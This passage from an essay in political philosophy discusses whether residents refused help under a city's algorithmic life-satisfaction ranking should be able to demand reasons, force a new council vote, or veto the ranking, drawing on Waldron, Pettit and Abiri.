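The objection has more force against a special right to reopen the ranking. Suppose Marta could demand a new vote because a computer applies the rule, but people refused under a rule that officials apply could not. The city might then return to officials' unwritten judgement, which would make the trade-offs even harder for residents to see. The council could avoid this by giving the same right to people affected by any rule that rations an important service, whether officials or a computer apply it.

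### Demanding reasons, forcing reconsideration and vetoing

Much of the disagreement about challenges comes from treating three powers as one, although the objections to allowing challenges affect each power differently. A power to demand reasons would let Marta make the council explain its objective and answer her objection. A power to force reconsideration would let her make the council debate the objective and vote again. A veto would let her stop the council from using the objective, either directly or through a judge or panel that upheld her complaint.

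| Objection | Demanding reasons | Forcing reconsideration | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes should settle reasonable disagreement | No conflict | No conflict if elected members make the new decision | Direct conflict |
| Rules become unstable | No conflict | Some risk, which fixed dates reduce | Serious risk |
| Organised groups benefit most | Small cost in staff time | They may dominate the agenda | They may block policies that help others |
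| Algorithms face a double standard | Applies if similar policies need no reasons | Applies if nobody can reopen similar policies | Applies if nobody can block similar policies |

Only the argument from equal votes concerns the veto alone. Waldron says he is arguing against "strong judicial review", in which courts can refuse to apply a law. British courts have a weaker power. They can declare that an Act of Parliament conflicts with human rights, but the Act stays in force, and a minister may then use a fast procedure to amend it. A court can therefore prompt reconsideration of a law without deciding the outcome.

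In practice, though, a power to force reconsideration can come close to a veto. Canadian legislatures can pass laws "notwithstanding" certain constitutional rights but rarely do so. Waldron thinks this wording misrepresents them, because it makes a legislature that merely interprets a right differently from the courts appear to be setting the right aside. A panel reviewing the city's weights could create the same difficulty if it announced that the council was treating lonely people unjustly. The councillors would be freer to decide for themselves if the panel said what they had failed to consider without recommending particular weights.

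Such a panel would also help reconcile Pettit and Waldron. Pettit wants the people who hear a challenge to be separate from those who made the decision, since otherwise challengers would have no confidence in the process. Waldron wants elected members to have the last word. The panel could decide whether a complaint deserves a new vote, which the council could then hold.

The power to demand reasons raises the fewest objections, but on its own it may achieve little. Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that transparency is meaningful only if it connects to people's lives and helps make action possible. The council could publish an excellent defence of equal weights every year without ever reconsidering them.

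Abiri distinguishes alignment, which concerns whether an AI system pursues the right objectives safely, from legitimacy, which concerns whether the people subject to the system believe that somebody had the right to set those objectives. Social media companies gave people new ways to speak and organise, but many still questioned the companies' right to make the rules. To gain legitimacy, Abiri argues, an organisation should offer "a credible second look", which means an easy way to complain, an impartial review by a deadline, and remedies that can change the rules as well as individual outcomes. Abiri cites the psychologist Tom Tyler's research, which found that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily if they have had a say, been treated respectfully and received a clear explanation. Marta might therefore accept equal weights after a fair second vote, even if she still thought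 them wrong.

Her acceptance would not show that the weights were right. Abiri also cites a study in which Chinese respondents saw even online censorship as more legitimate when it followed legal forms. A courteous hearing could similarly reconcile people to an objective that the council ought to drop. Abiri recognises the danger of empty procedure and wants reviewers to have guaranteed access to the records and a visible way for their findings to change policy.

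A veto is still justified for some complaints. Courts already stop public bodies from discriminating unlawfully, and Waldron accepts that his argument fails in a society where most people care little about minority rights. Even there, he would first ask whether judges were any less prejudiced than legislators.

### Does disagreement about the good life change the answer?

Ranking people by life satisfaction seems to commit the city to one view of what makes a life good. Residents who care more about independence, duty or faith could object that the city is imposing a philosophy they reasonably reject. Binns's standard rules out justifications that depend on a controversial doctrine, and Pettit excludes appeals to ideals that others don't share. The city therefore can't defend its ranking by claiming that a good life simply is a satisfying one.

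The city could argue more modestly that most people care how satisfied they are, that the survey is cheap, and that the answers give a rough idea of whom a regular visitor would help. Someone who rejects the philosophy could accept this. But if the city admits that satisfaction is only a rough guide, it also has to listen when people show where it is wrong.

The council can reply that it has to allocate its 100 places somehow. Ranking applicants by whether they can wash and dress, or by how ill they are, would also favour some views of a good life over others. Waldron thinks equal votes should decide when people reasonably disagree, as they do here. If neither Marta nor Henrik can show that their view is correct, neither has a good claim to impose it on the majority.

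Both arguments can be right, because they concern different powers. Disagreement about the good life strengthens Marta's claim to reasons, since the city is asking her to live with a judgement she may reasonably reject. It also strengthens her claim to reconsideration, because people learn partly from experience what an objective does to their lives, and nobody had that experience when the council first voted. But it weakens her claim to a veto over the choice of measure or the weights. If she could block the use of life satisfaction because it rests on a contested view, Henrik could block her alternative for the same reason, and the city would have no ranking.

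Some complaints don't depend on any theory of wellbeing. If the city lowered people's scores because of their race, those people could object whether they valued satisfaction, independence or faith. A veto in such cases protects people with very different views of a good life, so disagreement about wellbeing is no reason to remove it.

The council should also claim only that its vote settled how to allocate visitors. A vote cannot make life satisfaction the same thing as wellbeing, or make Marta wrong about her own life. If the refusal letter said that most councillors had voted for this ranking, she would know that she had lost a vote and could try to win the next one.
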